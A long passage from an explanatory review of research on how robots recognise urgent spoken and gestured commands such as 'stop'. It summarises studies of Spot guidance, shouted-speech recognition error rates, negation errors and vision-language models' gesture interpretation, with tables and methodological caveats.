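When the robot is in the same room, people can gesture to it and choose where to stand. Zhang, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *Walk Along*, had 218 people guide Spot, a dog-sized four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, along a winding route. They could command it to walk forward, rotate left or rotate right. Each person completed the route four times, using voice or gestures and either standing at the start or walking with the robot. An augmented-reality headset picked up the commands and displayed a reminder of them.

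After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 5 how intuitively their commands matched the robot's movements. At the end they named a favourite.

| Condition | Intuitiveness | Left-right mistakes per 100 trials | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, walking | 4.56 | 12 | 53% |
| Voice, standing | 4.25 | 14 | 13% |
| Gesture, walking | 4.37 | 3 | 23% |
| Gesture, standing | 3.96 | 21 | 4% |

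(Most of the remaining participants preferred voice or gestures without choosing between walking and standing.)

Speaking while walking was the most intuitive and most popular combination. Gesturing while standing still was the least intuitive and least popular, with 47% of participants naming it their least favourite. But gesturing while walking produced the fewest left-right mistakes, so how well gestures worked for giving directions depended heavily on whether people were walking or standing still.

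People got confused because "left" meant the robot's left. Spot's left is also yours when it walks away from you, but it is your right when Spot comes toward you, so you have to rotate the scene in your head before giving the command. If you use a gesture, your hand then points one way while the robot turns the other. Most of the mistakes with gestures made while standing still happened in this position. When people could walk around, they partly avoided the problem by getting behind the robot. They faced roughly the same way as Spot 47% of the time with gestures and 42% with voice, compared with about 29% when they had to stand still.

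This result is worrying for urgent commands, although the experiment wasn't about them. A person in a robot's path usually sees it from the front and has no time to walk round behind it. If they shout "Left!", they could mean their own left or the robot's, and they may not have worked out which. "Stop" avoids this problem because it doesn't need a direction.

Participants using their voice sometimes said a command twice, to be clear or because Spot hadn't reacted yet. The system queued the second command and carried it out straight after the first, so saying "rotate left" twice turned the robot right round. Mistaken duplicates occurred about 20 times per 100 trials with voice and 9 times with gestures. Frightened people could well repeat themselves more, and a robot that treats each repetition as a new command would then overshoot, though repeating "stop" should be harmless by comparison.

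A spoken command took about a second to say and another 1.2 seconds to process, and a gesture had to stay in view for at least 2.1 seconds. Spot walked a metre every three seconds, so if a stop command had gone through the same recognisers, the robot would have travelled about 70 cm before reacting. Zhang and colleagues chose this slow gait because a faster one might have intimidated people.

Across both conditions, 62 people, or 29%, preferred gestures. They found gestures more engaging and thought that a moving hand conveyed a direction more naturally than a word. Some preferred gestures even though speaking was faster, because a repeated voice command might send Spot off course. Zhang and colleagues counted the preferences by hand but used ChatGPT to summarise the reasons from the interview transcripts. When they also used ChatGPT to count the preferences, it identified only 45 people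 who preferred gestures, so its summary may underrepresent this group.

Participants preferred voice partly because of the equipment. They rated voice recognition at 4.60 out of 5 and gesture recognition at 4.22, some couldn't keep their hand in the headset's view, and the gesture for turning right strained the wrist. The sample was also unusual: 216 of the 218 participants were master's students on a human-robot interaction course, and the whole group's average age was 23.5. Zhang and colleagues expect other people to make more mistakes. The experiment used a fixed set of three commands, none of them "stop", so it didn't test what people would do if they had to find their own words or gestures.

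### How people correct a mistake

In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), participants chose their own words and gestures. The researchers told 42 participants that they would be teaching a "trainee robot" to sort twelve items of clothing into four baskets. The "robot" was a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses. The actor made no deliberate mistakes with 16 of the participants. With the other 26, the actor got six of the twelve items wrong, usually by dropping something in the wrong basket, and then either helped correct the mistake or left the participant to correct it.

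A person played the "robot", so this is evidence about how people correct someone pretending to be a machine. Some participants said they used the same strategies as with smart assistants, which gives some reason to expect similar behaviour with a real robot. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with one.

Many corrections were verbal. Participants repeated the instruction more loudly, added detail or explained what had gone wrong. When the actor's behaviour showed that an instruction had failed, one participant replaced it with "in the basket on your right hand side that is nearest to you" and added "not the one far from you". This is a considerate way to instruct a person, but a model like the one Li and colleagues tested could fail because of the "not".

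Another participant saw that the actor was about to drop an item in the wrong basket and said "No, not that one". This was in effect a stop command, but a robot that listens only for the word "stop" would have dropped the item.

Participants also pointed more when things went wrong. They pointed with a still finger about 10 times each when the actor made no deliberate mistakes, 14 times when the actor made mistakes and helped to correct them, and 20 times when the actor made mistakes and didn't help. They also touched their own faces, stared and laughed. One participant reacted to two separate mistakes by laughing, saying "no", taking the item out of the wrong basket and then making a polite request to try again, in that order both times. Software that responded only to the request would have missed three earlier signs of trouble.

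Other reactions were easy to misread. People often said "oh" or "ok" in response to a mistake, so someone who stopped the robot arm in Sangchai and colleagues' study and then muttered "ok" in resignation could set it moving again. Mistakes also didn't stop participants from being polite. They said "please" 420 times over items with mistakes and 244 times over items without, and "sorry" 31 times compared with 15. These are raw counts, and people talk more when they have something to correct, so they don't show that each sentence became more polite. But they are a reason not to design a robot to expect blunt orders whenever it makes a mistake.

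Reactions also faded over successive mistakes. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned toward the actor after the first mistake, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". If people react similarly to real robots, a system that detects errors from human reactions will get its clearest signal from the first mistake and weaker signals from later ones.

Some people gave up on instructions. When the actor failed to pick up an item, one participant started to ask again and then said "I tell you what I'll pick it up for you!" This was harmless with laundry and an actor, but someone who did the same after a robot arm failed to follow a command would be reaching into the space where the arm was working.

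### What happens under pressure

None of these experiments tested real stress. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to finish as fast as possible, but a slow or mistaken command only made the trial longer. People in danger may plausibly give shorter commands, leave out the object and mix up left and right, but calm people do the same things, so these habits are hard to use as signs of urgency.

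*Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (Lukin, Pollard and colleagues, 2018) found that instructions to the SCOUT robot grew from an average of 6.1 words in training to 7.3 in the first main trial and 8.1 in the second. Operators also tended to chain more instructions together as they gained experience. A short command may therefore come from someone who is frightened or from someone new to the robot. A robot with a record of a person's usual style might be able to tell the difference, but it won't have that record for a stranger who shouts at it.

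Calm people also leave things out. In Traum's lecture, an operator says "Proceed forward" and the robot has to ask how far. Researchers analysed how the hidden assistant passed on instructions in 168 of the dialogues. About 70% of the instructions could be passed on in the same words or close equivalents. The other 30% depended on the surroundings, the earlier conversation or assumptions about the robot. For example, "turn east ninety degrees" became "turn left 90 degrees", which is correct only if the robot is facing south. Urgency may widen these gaps, but it more certainly takes away the time to ask about them.

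The left-right mistakes with Spot came largely from where people stood. Working out a robot's left while standing in front of it takes mental effort, so mistakes should be more common when people have less time, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the time available.

Researchers have begun to simulate emergencies. In 2019, Chaffey and colleagues built a virtual-reality wildfire to study how people communicate with a swarm of robots (the work is on Traum's publication list). A simulation can add time pressure and distraction without putting anyone at risk, though participants know that the fire isn't real. A useful experiment on stop commands would give the same people the same task with and without a sudden hazard, and record the first thing they say and do. It would also have to record their voices, since stress can change how people sound as well as which words they use.

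The raised palm in the kitchen example is an assumption too. Zhang and colleagues prescribed the gestures for Spot, including a closed fist that meant "no command". Barnard and colleagues let people move freely, but more than half of the recorded gestures were static hand poses, a category that doesn't separate a raised palm from any other hand held still. To find out which gesture people expect to work, researchers can run an elicitation study, in which they show participants an effect, such as a robot stopping, and ask for a gesture that would cause it. This method is useful for designing a gesture vocabulary because it shows how far people agree. But participants have time to think and usually have their hands free. Someone who sees a hot pan moving toward a child may be holding a plate, or may reach for the child and make no gesture to the robot at all.

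## Speech recognition tests: shouted and distressed voices

When people shout at a robot, they use different words and also say them differently. Their voices get louder and higher, and their vowels tend to lengthen. Calm speakers change their voices in much the same way when there is background noise. In a kitchen with the extractor fan running, most people raise their voices without deciding to, which phoneticians call the Lombard effect after the French doctor Étienne Lombard. More of the sound's energy also moves into the higher frequencies. Fear or hurry can also make people talk faster, so stress doesn't change every voice in the same way.

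Speech recognisers learn to match sounds to words mostly from recordings of calm speech. They distinguish vowels largely by the resonances of the mouth and throat. People open their jaws wider to shout, which raises the lowest resonance and can make one vowel resemble another. Shouting also amplifies vowels more than consonants, so a recogniser can easily miss the "d" and "t" in "don't". If the speaker is close, the shout may overload the microphone and distort the recording.

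### The BERSt recordings

*BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of recordings called BERSt. Working at home, 98 professional actors recorded themselves on smartphones, producing 4,526 clips that last almost four hours in total. Nearly all the actors spoke mainly English in daily life. Their accents came from several countries, and 26 of them had a non-native accent.

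An app gave the actor a phrase, one of seven emotions and one of 19 phone positions. The positions started next to the actor's face and ended on the other side of a wall, with variations such as face down on a soft surface or inside a bag. In each position the actor spoke, shouted and screamed the phrase. Listeners in a pilot had trouble separating three levels of loudness, so the final labels are "shouting" and "not shouting". The 14 phrases cover the sounds of English but are nonsense, such as "heavy undersea birthday pumpkins", so a recogniser gets almost no help from context.

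Tuttösí and colleagues then ran five recognisers on the recordings without training them further. Two were versions of OpenAI's Whisper, two came from Nvidia (FastConformer and QuartzNet), and the fifth was Wav2Vec2, an older model from Facebook. The table gives their word error rates as rounded percentages.

| Condition | Whisper medium | Whisper turbo | FastConformer | QuartzNet | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
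| *Hours of speech in training* | *680,000* | *680,000* | *24,500* | *3,500* | *960* |
| All recordings | 31 | 30 | 41 | 65 | 76 |
| Not shouted | 24 | 23 | 31 | 51 | 62 |
| Shouted | 40 | 37 | 52 | 83 | 95 |
| Phone near the body | 25 | 22 | 34 | 55 | 65 |
| 1–2 metres away | 27 | 27 | 39 | 64 | 73 |
| Across the room | 35 | 32 | 44 | 73 | 85 |
| Outside the room | 45 | 45 | 53 | 81 | 93 |
| Neutral | 23 | 22 | 34 | 58 | 70 |
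| Disgust | 24 | 23 | 35 | 58 | 69 |
| Anger | 29 | 26 | 40 | 65 | 76 |
| Joy | 32 | 30 | 44 | 69 | 79 |
| Surprise | 36 | 33 | 47 | 73 | 82 |
| Fear | 36 | 34 | 45 | 72 | 83 |
| Sadness | 39 | 39 | 39 | 61 | 74 |
| Neutral, not shouted, near the body | 17 | 18 | 25 | 39 | 50 |

All five models made more errors on shouted speech, between 1.5 and 1.7 times as many as on the rest. Tuttösí and colleagues call the Whisper models the most robust because their error rates rose by only 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 33 for QuartzNet and Wav2Vec2, but the Whisper models also started with lower error rates. The models trained on more speech made fewer errors overall. This may be because their training included a wider range of voices, though the models also differ in size and design.

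The comparison between shouting and speaking is fairly well controlled, since the same actor said the same phrase in the same room at each level of loudness. However, the researchers discarded clips in which the phone had picked up only noise, and those were presumably spoken more often than shouted. The remaining calm recordings may therefore be the easier ones to recognize, at least at long range, which could distort the comparison. The figures for the farthest positions also leave out the worst cases.

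The results also give distance and loudness separately, so they don't show whether shouting from the next room improves recognition. A louder voice reaches the microphone more clearly but is harder to transcribe. Designers of robots for homes with several rooms would want to know which effect is larger.

Emotion made less difference than distance. Neutral and disgusted voices were the easiest for all five models, and fear was harder than anger for all of them. The Whisper models did worst on sad voices, possibly because the actors often sobbed loudly, as the people cleaning the data noticed. The labels record the emotion that the app prompted the actors to express, and nobody had yet checked whether listeners would hear it.

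We can't tell from these figures how often a robot would mishear "stop". Even with a neutral, unshouted voice next to the phone, Whisper got more than one word in six wrong, while recognisers often get less than 10% of words wrong on standard tests. The nonsense phrases and the phones in bags and pockets probably explain much of the difference, and real commands are easier to guess than "ripped ocean jumper". But the fear was acted, and real fear may be harder to transcribe.

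### Short commands

Tuttösí and colleagues cite earlier tests on emotional recordings in which neutral speech did not always have the lowest error rate, possibly because the neutral recordings tended to be shorter. In his doctoral thesis, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2025), Yuanchao Li examined utterance length, parts of speech and the emotional charge of individual words, and found that recognition errors follow systematic patterns linked to particular kinds of word and emotional expression. A comparison between angry and neutral speech can therefore be misleading if the two sets contain different sentences. BERSt avoids this by using the same phrases for every emotion, but that also means it can't show how utterance length affects recognition.

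Urgent commands tend to be short as well as spoken in a voice that is hard to recognise, so a recogniser has few surrounding words to help it identify an unclear one. If "pan" is muffled in "put the pan on the back burner", the recogniser can use the rest of the sentence to narrow down what the word could be. A shouted "Left!" provides no such context. If the speech detector starts a fraction of a second late, it may also cut off most of the shouted command, but only one word of the longer instruction.

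Word error rate, the usual score for recognisers, can hide this problem. Suppose a household robot hears 100 ordinary instructions of ten words each and ten urgent commands of one word each (invented numbers). If the recogniser gets 20 of the 1,000 ordinary words wrong (2%) and mishears five of the urgent commands, its overall word error rate is 25 out of 1,010, or about 2.5%. An engineer who looked only at that figure would think the recogniser was excellent, even though it misheard half of the urgent commands.

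Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on recordings of people in the United States saying the names of US streets. The average transcription error rate was 44%, even though speech recognition systems have low error rates on standard benchmarks. The wrong transcripts would have caused routing distance errors twice as large for people whose main language wasn't English.

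Street names are harder to recognise than "stop", which appears many times in every recogniser's training data. They are closer to the names of people, rooms or products that a robot would have to pick out in "Get away from Niamh!" Zhou and colleagues also trained models further on fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings with varied pronunciations, which gave a relative improvement in accuracy of nearly 60% for speakers whose main language wasn't English. A robot's urgent vocabulary is small enough for the same approach, but the artificial voices would have to shout convincingly for it to help with BERSt's problem.

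*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) compared speech recognisers for use in human-robot interaction and found that models with similar benchmark scores differed significantly in performance, bias and tendency to hallucinate, or produce words that nobody said. A designer therefore can't choose a recogniser by its published score alone. A test with shouts from the robot's likely users, recorded through its own microphones while its motors are running, would be more informative.

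### Wrong words instead of gaps

Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, tested the recogniser for a voice-operated memory assistant by adding noise at three levels to recordings of people reading aloud. They counted three kinds of error: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). They found that noise did not simply leave gaps in the transcript, which would at least have warned the robot that it had missed something.

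| Added noise | Word error rate | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.70% | 5.36% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Speech 20 dB above noise | 7.24% | 6.77% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| Speech 10 dB above noise | 9.29% | 8.67% | 0.20% | 0.42% |
| Speech 5 dB above noise | 10.58% | 9.85% | 0.27% | 0.46% |

At the loudest noise level, where the speech still had about three times the power of the noise, 93% of the errors were substitutions, meaning the system heard the wrong word. A light artificial echo, like that of an ordinary room, had almost the same effect as the loudest noise. The error rate was 10.03%, and most of the errors were again substitutions. Echo from hard kitchen surfaces may therefore be as much of a problem as noise from the extractor fan.

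The test covered only part of the planned recordings (672 of 2,620 at the loudest level), so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern. It also used only one recogniser. The researchers added the noise after recording the readers, so the recordings don't include the changes people make to their speech in real noise, such as raising their voices.

BERSt doesn't count wrong and missing words separately, but its results suggest a similar pattern for shouting. Whisper medium got about 40% of the words in shouted speech wrong but only 19% of the characters. If it had mostly dropped whole words, the two figures would be closer together, so many of the errors were probably words spelled somewhat like the right ones.

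These errors are hard to notice because the transcript still reads well. Suppose a robot is supporting a patient and a carer shouts "Don't let go!" The recogniser might output any of three wrong transcripts, all invented here. As with "Stop, not there", the error rate is one in three each time:

- **"Don't let it go"** adds a word, but the meaning survives.
- **"Let go"** loses a word. The robot receives a complete, common instruction that it is able to carry out.
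- **"Won't let go"** gets one consonant wrong. The sentence now sounds like a complaint that the gripper has jammed, and the obvious way to help is to open it.

When the smart-home system misheard "Heat down" as "Feet down", the result was odd enough for a later check to catch. An error that confuses "Let go" with "Won't let go" would be harder to catch, because neither phrase contains a gap, an unknown word or an impossible action.

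Lost or altered negations seem to be unusually harmful. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) studied voice agents that respond to spoken requests by calling software tools. When a transcript contained an error in a negation, the agent took a wrong action in 20 of 42 cases, compared with 35 of 104 for errors in numbers and 19 of 201 for errors in function words (small grammatical words such as "the"). An error in a negation was therefore about five times as likely to precede a wrong action as one in a function word. These figures show only associations, because a transcript with several errors could count in more than one category. None of the agents controlled a robot.

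One precaution is for the recogniser to pass on its other candidate transcripts along with the best one. If "Let go" ranks first and "Don't let go" a close second, the robot can detect that they call for opposite actions and keep holding on while it asks which was meant. Li used such ranked lists in his thesis, but to help a language model correct transcripts of emotional speech. The precaution fails when the right words aren't on the list, which is more likely if the speech detector cut them off.

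Another precaution is to set confidence thresholds for risky actions according to how harmful a mistake would be, as with the thresholds for halting while holding a pan or a patient. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) derives such thresholds for voice agents. In its example, an agent should act without asking if it is at least 85% sure that an authorised user wanted the action. If a mistake would be ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 97%. Letting go of a patient calls for at least the higher threshold.

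To reach that level, the robot must be confident that it transcribed the words correctly, that they were meant for it, and that the speaker was entitled to give the order. If it is 95% sure of each and the three are independent, the combined probability is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the robot should ask before letting go. This calculation relies on accurate probabilities, and Latif and colleagues acknowledge that models' confidence estimates are often wrong. A recogniser may well give a high confidence score to a transcript in which it has replaced "don't" with "won't".

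In 2023, Chang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Multimodal Speech Recognition for Language-Guided Embodied Agents*, proposed a recogniser that uses camera images as well as sound to choose between similar words. This should help it distinguish "pan" from "pen". It seems less likely to help with "don't", which has no visible counterpart, although an image of the robot holding up a patient should make "let go" a less plausible interpretation.

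### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript omits most of what a bystander would use to judge whether a shout was serious. It doesn't record how loud or high the voice was, where the speaker stood, or whether the words were rushed. "Okay, keep going" reads the same whether the speaker was cheerful or hesitated for two seconds before "keep". A system with several microphones can estimate the direction of a voice, but that estimate is also lost unless the designer passes it on separately.

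Latif and colleagues tested how much the sound of speech helps a system decide whether someone is talking to it. Their recordings, some of them from smart glasses, included side talk, meaning remarks addressed to somebody else. When an audio language model acted directly on the audio, it carried out 41.2% of the side talk as if it were a command. The researchers then added a separate step to decide whether to act. The share fell to 21.6% when the model used a transcript to determine who was being addressed, and to 7.9% when the same model used the audio.

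Only the form of the input changed, so this is strong evidence that the voice carries information about the addressee. The extra step also had a drawback, since the versions they tested served only 83–85% of valid requests, even assuming that clarifying questions succeeded. Direction seems to be part of the useful information. Latif and colleagues cite a test on smart glasses in which cues from several microphones raised one model's rejection of side talk from 85.4% to 93.9%.

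They designed their system for actions such as placing an order, where doing nothing is usually safe. When its rules tie, it defaults to silence. A moving robot that doesn't respond to "stop" keeps moving, so a designer would have to reverse that default for stop commands. Their tests also count silence as correct when a new speaker repeats the user's command. That is sensible for unlocking a door, but it would make the robot ignore a visitor who was the first to notice the child and call "stop".

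Text also tends to lose the timing of speech. In a simulation by Latif and colleagues, a system that responded immediately often acted on words the speaker was about to correct, as in "fifty, sorry, fifteen". Waiting before risky actions cut the share of such mistakes from 38.6% to 2.4% and added 0.44 seconds of delay. They did not confirm this result on recorded speech. It makes sense for a robot to wait before letting go of something, but not before stopping.

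*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether systems change their decisions when the voice gives them a reason to. It compared 28 systems on unsafe execution, meaning carrying out a request when the voice called for a protective response. For 23 of them, the researchers could compare the system's response to the audio with its response to its own transcript of that audio. Hearing the audio lowered unsafe execution by 12 percentage points on average and did not make the systems overcautious. The improvement was statistically clear for 11 of the 23.

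The four leading systems still executed requests unsafely more often than volunteers, who did so in 18% of cases. The gap was about 15 percentage points on the same requests, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 27 points. A system can also get a low score for unsafe execution by answering most risky requests with a question, which in the kitchen might come too late to prevent an accident with the pan.

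Other evidence suggests that models make little use of how a voice sounds, even when they receive the audio. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested assistants that see and hear from the wearer's viewpoint, found that models did not reliably become more careful when the voice suggested a vulnerable speaker, for example through apparent age. A robot built on such a model might respond to a frightened child much as it would to an adult who spoke the same words.

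Results on BERSt suggest that loudness can easily mislead a separate distress detector. Tuttösí and colleagues ran an existing emotion recogniser on the clips acted as joy, anger, sadness or neutral, and it labelled most of them as anger. They suspect that the shouting caused this. A robot using this model as an alarm would also react to cheerful shouting, such as someone calling from the next room that dinner is ready.

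Loudness is a poor guide to vocal effort because it also depends on distance. A shout from the hall can be no louder at the microphone than a remark made beside it. Small irregularities in the voice, a possible sign of fear, depended mostly on where the phone was. Pitch was much higher in shouted than in unshouted speech at every phone position, so a robot could use it to help recognise a distant shout, though people's ordinary voices also differ in pitch. The robot still wouldn't know whether the person was frightened, angry or just far away, but recognising a shout would give it a reason to slow down before trusting the transcript.

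## Gesture recognition tests: the same hand sign in different places

A robot that can't trust its transcript may still be able to see a raised palm. It then has to name the gesture and decide how to respond. The name depends mostly on the shape of the hand, but the right response depends on where the person is and what is happening around them. A raised palm is probably a greeting in a living room, but it is an order to stop beside a crane that is moving a load. In *GIVE*, an open palm means that the person is ready to take the object the robot is holding. A system that responded the same way in all three places could be wrong in two of them, even if it named the gesture correctly each time.

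### One palm, eight settings

In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) scored gesture recognition separately from the choice of response. They took 100 photographs of each of six gestures and paired each photograph with eight written settings, which gave 4,800 items. The gestures were an open palm, a closed fist, a pointing finger, a finger to the lips, a thumbs up, and a thumb and little finger held out like a telephone. For each item, a vision-language model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: halt at once, slow down or raise an alert, fetch help, take no action, or treat the case as unclear and check with a person.

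The same photograph can therefore have several correct answers. For the raised palm, they were:

| Setting | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Building site, crane moving a load | Halt |
| Factory floor, within reach of a robot arm | Halt |
| Road lane with moving traffic | Halt |
| Hospital ward, beside an occupied bed | Halt |
| Pedestrian crossing, one car waiting | Slow down or alert |
| Care home, nobody else in the room | Slow down or alert |
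| Living room, someone resting nearby | No action |
| No information | Unclear |

OpenAI's GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response for only 53.3% of the items. The four other models, which anyone can download and run, did worse on both tasks. The table also shows how many times each model chose to halt, because a low overall score can come from missed stops, false stops or other errors.

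| Model | Gesture named | Right response | Halts when needed (of 500) | Halts when not needed (of 4,300) | "Unclear" answers (correct for 1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 53.3% | 391 | 281 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.9% | 39.5% | 409 | 953 | 16 |
| InternVL2 | 64.2% | 46.8% | 342 | 539 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.5% | 32.4% | 373 | 1,430 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.8% | 32.9% | 497 | 2,473 | 0 |

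LLaVA-NeXT missed almost no stops, but only because it halted for 62% of all items. GPT-4o missed 109 of the 500 necessary halts. In 99 of those cases it chose to slow down or raise an alert, and in the other ten it answered "unclear". It never chose to take no action, whereas InternVL2 did so in 114 of the 500. GPT-4o's record on stop signals is therefore better than 53.3% suggests. Most of its errors were on items that called for slowing down or raising an alert, where it was right on only 402 of 1,700.

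The models couldn't reliably combine a gesture with a place to reach a response, and recognizing the gestures better would have helped little. When Kim and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written name and description of the gesture's shape, the share of right responses rose by only 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. LLaVA-NeXT, which had misnamed more than half of the gestures, gained the least. The models did make some use of the pictures, since they scored at most 25% when given only the description of the setting.

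Four of the five models almost never answered that a case was unclear, although this was the correct answer for a quarter of the items. Qwen2.5-VL recognised the finger to the lips in 97.8% of cases but chose the right response in only 1%, because that gesture was nearly always marked unclear in the answer key. With no information about the setting, GPT-4o was right 34% of the time and the others between 14% and 17%. A robot built on one of the four models that almost never answered "unclear" would rarely ask what a gesture meant, even if its designer had written rules for asking.

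Someone who ignored the photographs and always gave the most common correct response for each setting would have scored 58.3%, higher than any of the models. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the guesser needs the answer key. The 4,800 items also test only 48 separate decisions, because all 100 photographs of a gesture share one correct answer in each setting. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the plausible range for GPT-4o's score was 40% to 66%, which includes 58.3%. The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o does worse than this guesser, though they are good evidence that it names gestures much better than it responds to them.

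The three authors, a faculty member and two doctoral students agreed on the 48 answers, and no other people took the test for comparison. Some of the answers are debatable. For example, a raised palm requires a halt beside a hospital bed but only an alert in a care home. The models saw still photographs, and they read about the crane instead of seeing it. They were also old by the time the results came out in August 2026. The version of GPT-4o dated from August 2024, Qwen2.5-VL from 2025 and the other three from 2024. Newer models may do much better, and testing them would take little effort, because Kim and colleagues calculate that 56 text-only questions are enough to show where a new model goes wrong.

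A more basic problem is that the place may be the wrong cue. In the answer key, every gesture made in the living room requires no action. That is reasonable for a room where someone is resting, but a robot that learned the rule "at home, a palm is a greeting" would keep moving the hot pan toward the child. The factory setting comes closer to the right cue because it includes a robot arm that is running. A home robot could likewise use its current task to interpret gestures, treating a palm as a stop signal while it is moving something dangerous and as a greeting while it is idle.

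### When the hand moves

Photographs leave out movement, which people use to tell gestures apart. A palm held still, waved from side to side or pushed forward can look the same in a single frame. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, filmed one actor making eight traffic gestures, such as stop, reverse and hail, against a white wall. They cut the clips into eight-frame pieces, each about a quarter of a second long, and asked three models that accept video to put each piece into one of nine categories.

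They graded the answers with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "stop" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of real stops that it identified. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. For example, LLaVA-NeXT's recall for halts in the *SafeGesture* test was 99.4%, but its precision was 16.7%. An ordinary average would give a respectable 58%, but the F1 score is 29%.

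The three models scored 0.14, 0.17 and 0.39, while descriptions written by human drivers scored 0.70 when sorted into the same categories. The two lowest-scoring models mostly repeated one label. Qwen2 labeled 56 of the 62 pieces "stop" and the other six "hail", so it was right a third of the time. VideoLLaMA2 labeled 53 pieces "hail".

The human score is a less useful baseline than it looks, because the drivers knew the title of each video and had seen all of it. Even so, they found some pieces hard to describe. In one clip the actor pushed both palms back and forth to tell the driver to reverse. VideoLLaMA2 called this a stop gesture, but one of the human drivers also wrote that it looked almost like a signal to stop or slow down. A quarter of a second may be too short to recognize a gesture. Bossen and colleagues used one actor and eight clips, which was enough to show that these models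 were unreliable but not to estimate how often they would fail on a street. They left out GPT-4o because it can't run inside a car without an internet connection.

In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on videos of real streets filmed from a car. Only 23 of the 346 videos in their collection showed someone gesturing to the driver. They added 23 videos in which pedestrians only looked at the car and 23 in which pedestrians neither gestured nor looked at it, and asked the model whether each video contained a gesture meant for the car. The model missed the gesture or answered that it was uncertain in 21 of the 23 videos with a gesture. It also gave wrong or uncertain answers for 26 of the 46 videos without one, most of them uncertain rather than wrong.

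One of the researchers watched all 21 failures to find out why they happened. In 16, the gesture was small, quick or hard to notice. People raised a hand only to the waist or chest, where it blended in with their clothes, or gestured while holding a shopping bag. One nod was so slight that the researcher couldn't find it even after several viewings. The other five gestures were clearer, and included hands above shoulder height and open palms with the fingers spread. In one failure, the model overlooked a stop gesture.

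The researchers also asked the model to explain its answers. Its explanations often referred to the surroundings. For example, a marked crossing suggested that pedestrians had no need to gesture, and someone standing close to the car and facing it suggested an interaction even when their hands were still. These explanations are only clues because, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. The finding about small gestures is firmer, since the human viewer reached it independently. The researchers conclude that large, deliberate and sustained gestures are easier for a model to interpret. People reacting in a hurry are unlikely to make such gestures.

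Purpose-built software does better but still has trouble with "stop". *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) used 180 videos of people gesturing as pedestrians. The program located 17 points on the body in each frame, calculated where the hands were and how fast they moved, and sorted the videos into "stop", "go", "thank or greet" and "no gesture". It was right 87% of the time overall but 71% for "stop". A hand raised overhead usually meant stop and a hand raised beside the head usually meant thanks, so the two overlapped. Hands tended to move faster in thanks and greetings, and adding speed to the measurements raised the program's score for "stop" from 59% to 71%.

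That improvement is probably smaller than it sounds. The percentages fit a test set of 54 videos with 17 stops. If so, the program got two more of them right. Mahdi and colleagues had also cropped each video to one person, trimmed it to the gesture and left out gestures that didn't fit their definitions, including a side-to-side wave meaning "stop it!" A robot would have to notice that a gesture had begun before classifying it, and GPT-4o usually failed at that step.

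### What a fixed code makes easier

Traffic police in China use eight standard arm signals, including stop, go forward, turn left and pull over. Their meanings are agreed beforehand, so identifying a signal is largely enough to know what it requires. Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, trained a recogniser on videos of these signals and tested it on about 16,800 short clips from other videos in the same collection. It classified 93.3% of them correctly. A program that always answered "no signal" would have scored 57%, because that share of the clips showed none.

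The recogniser uses only frames that a car would already have seen. It makes a new decision every four frames, based on the last 32 frames (a little over two seconds). Many published recognisers use the whole clip, including later frames that a car would not yet have when it needed to act.

Existing software first locates 17 points on the officer's body and gives each one a confidence score. The recogniser gives less weight to points with low scores. This matters most for wrists and elbows, which carry most of the meaning and are easily hidden or blurred. The recogniser then analyses how the points move together over the two seconds and adds a rough summary of the colours in the picture. During training, the researchers imposed an extra penalty for mistaking "stop" for a signal to move. On average, the first correct answer came 0.15 seconds after a signal began, excluding the time needed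 to process the video or brake.

The recogniser gives a command only when its confidence is above 51%, after an adjustment meant to make that confidence match how often it is right. Designers can also set this limit based on coverage, the share of cases in which the recogniser gives a command.

| Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Per 1,000 cases: answers given | Per 1,000 cases: wrong answers |
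|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% | 1,000 | 67 |
| 99% | 6.2% | 990 | 62 |
| 95% | 4.6% | 950 | 43 |
| 90% | 3.2% | 900 | 28 |

Reducing coverage from 100% to 90% withholds 100 answers and avoids about 39 errors, so about 60 of the withheld answers would have been right. This is worthwhile if the car can slow down and look again. But the car still needs a rule for what to do in the meantime, and if it continues whenever it gets no command, withholding answers has no benefit.

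"Stop" was the hardest signal here too, with an F1 score of 86%, while all the others scored above 90%. The recogniser caught 91% of the stretches that showed a stop signal and labelled nearly all the rest (8.5% of the total) as "no signal". The researchers find this somewhat reassuring, because it didn't mistake them for signals to move. But a car that is already moving could keep going after either error. About one in five of the recogniser's "stop" answers was false. These figures come from 513 overlapping stretches, which amount to a little over two minutes of stop signals. In a small additional test with artificially darkened video, the recogniser's average F1 score was 81%, compared with 92% in the main test.

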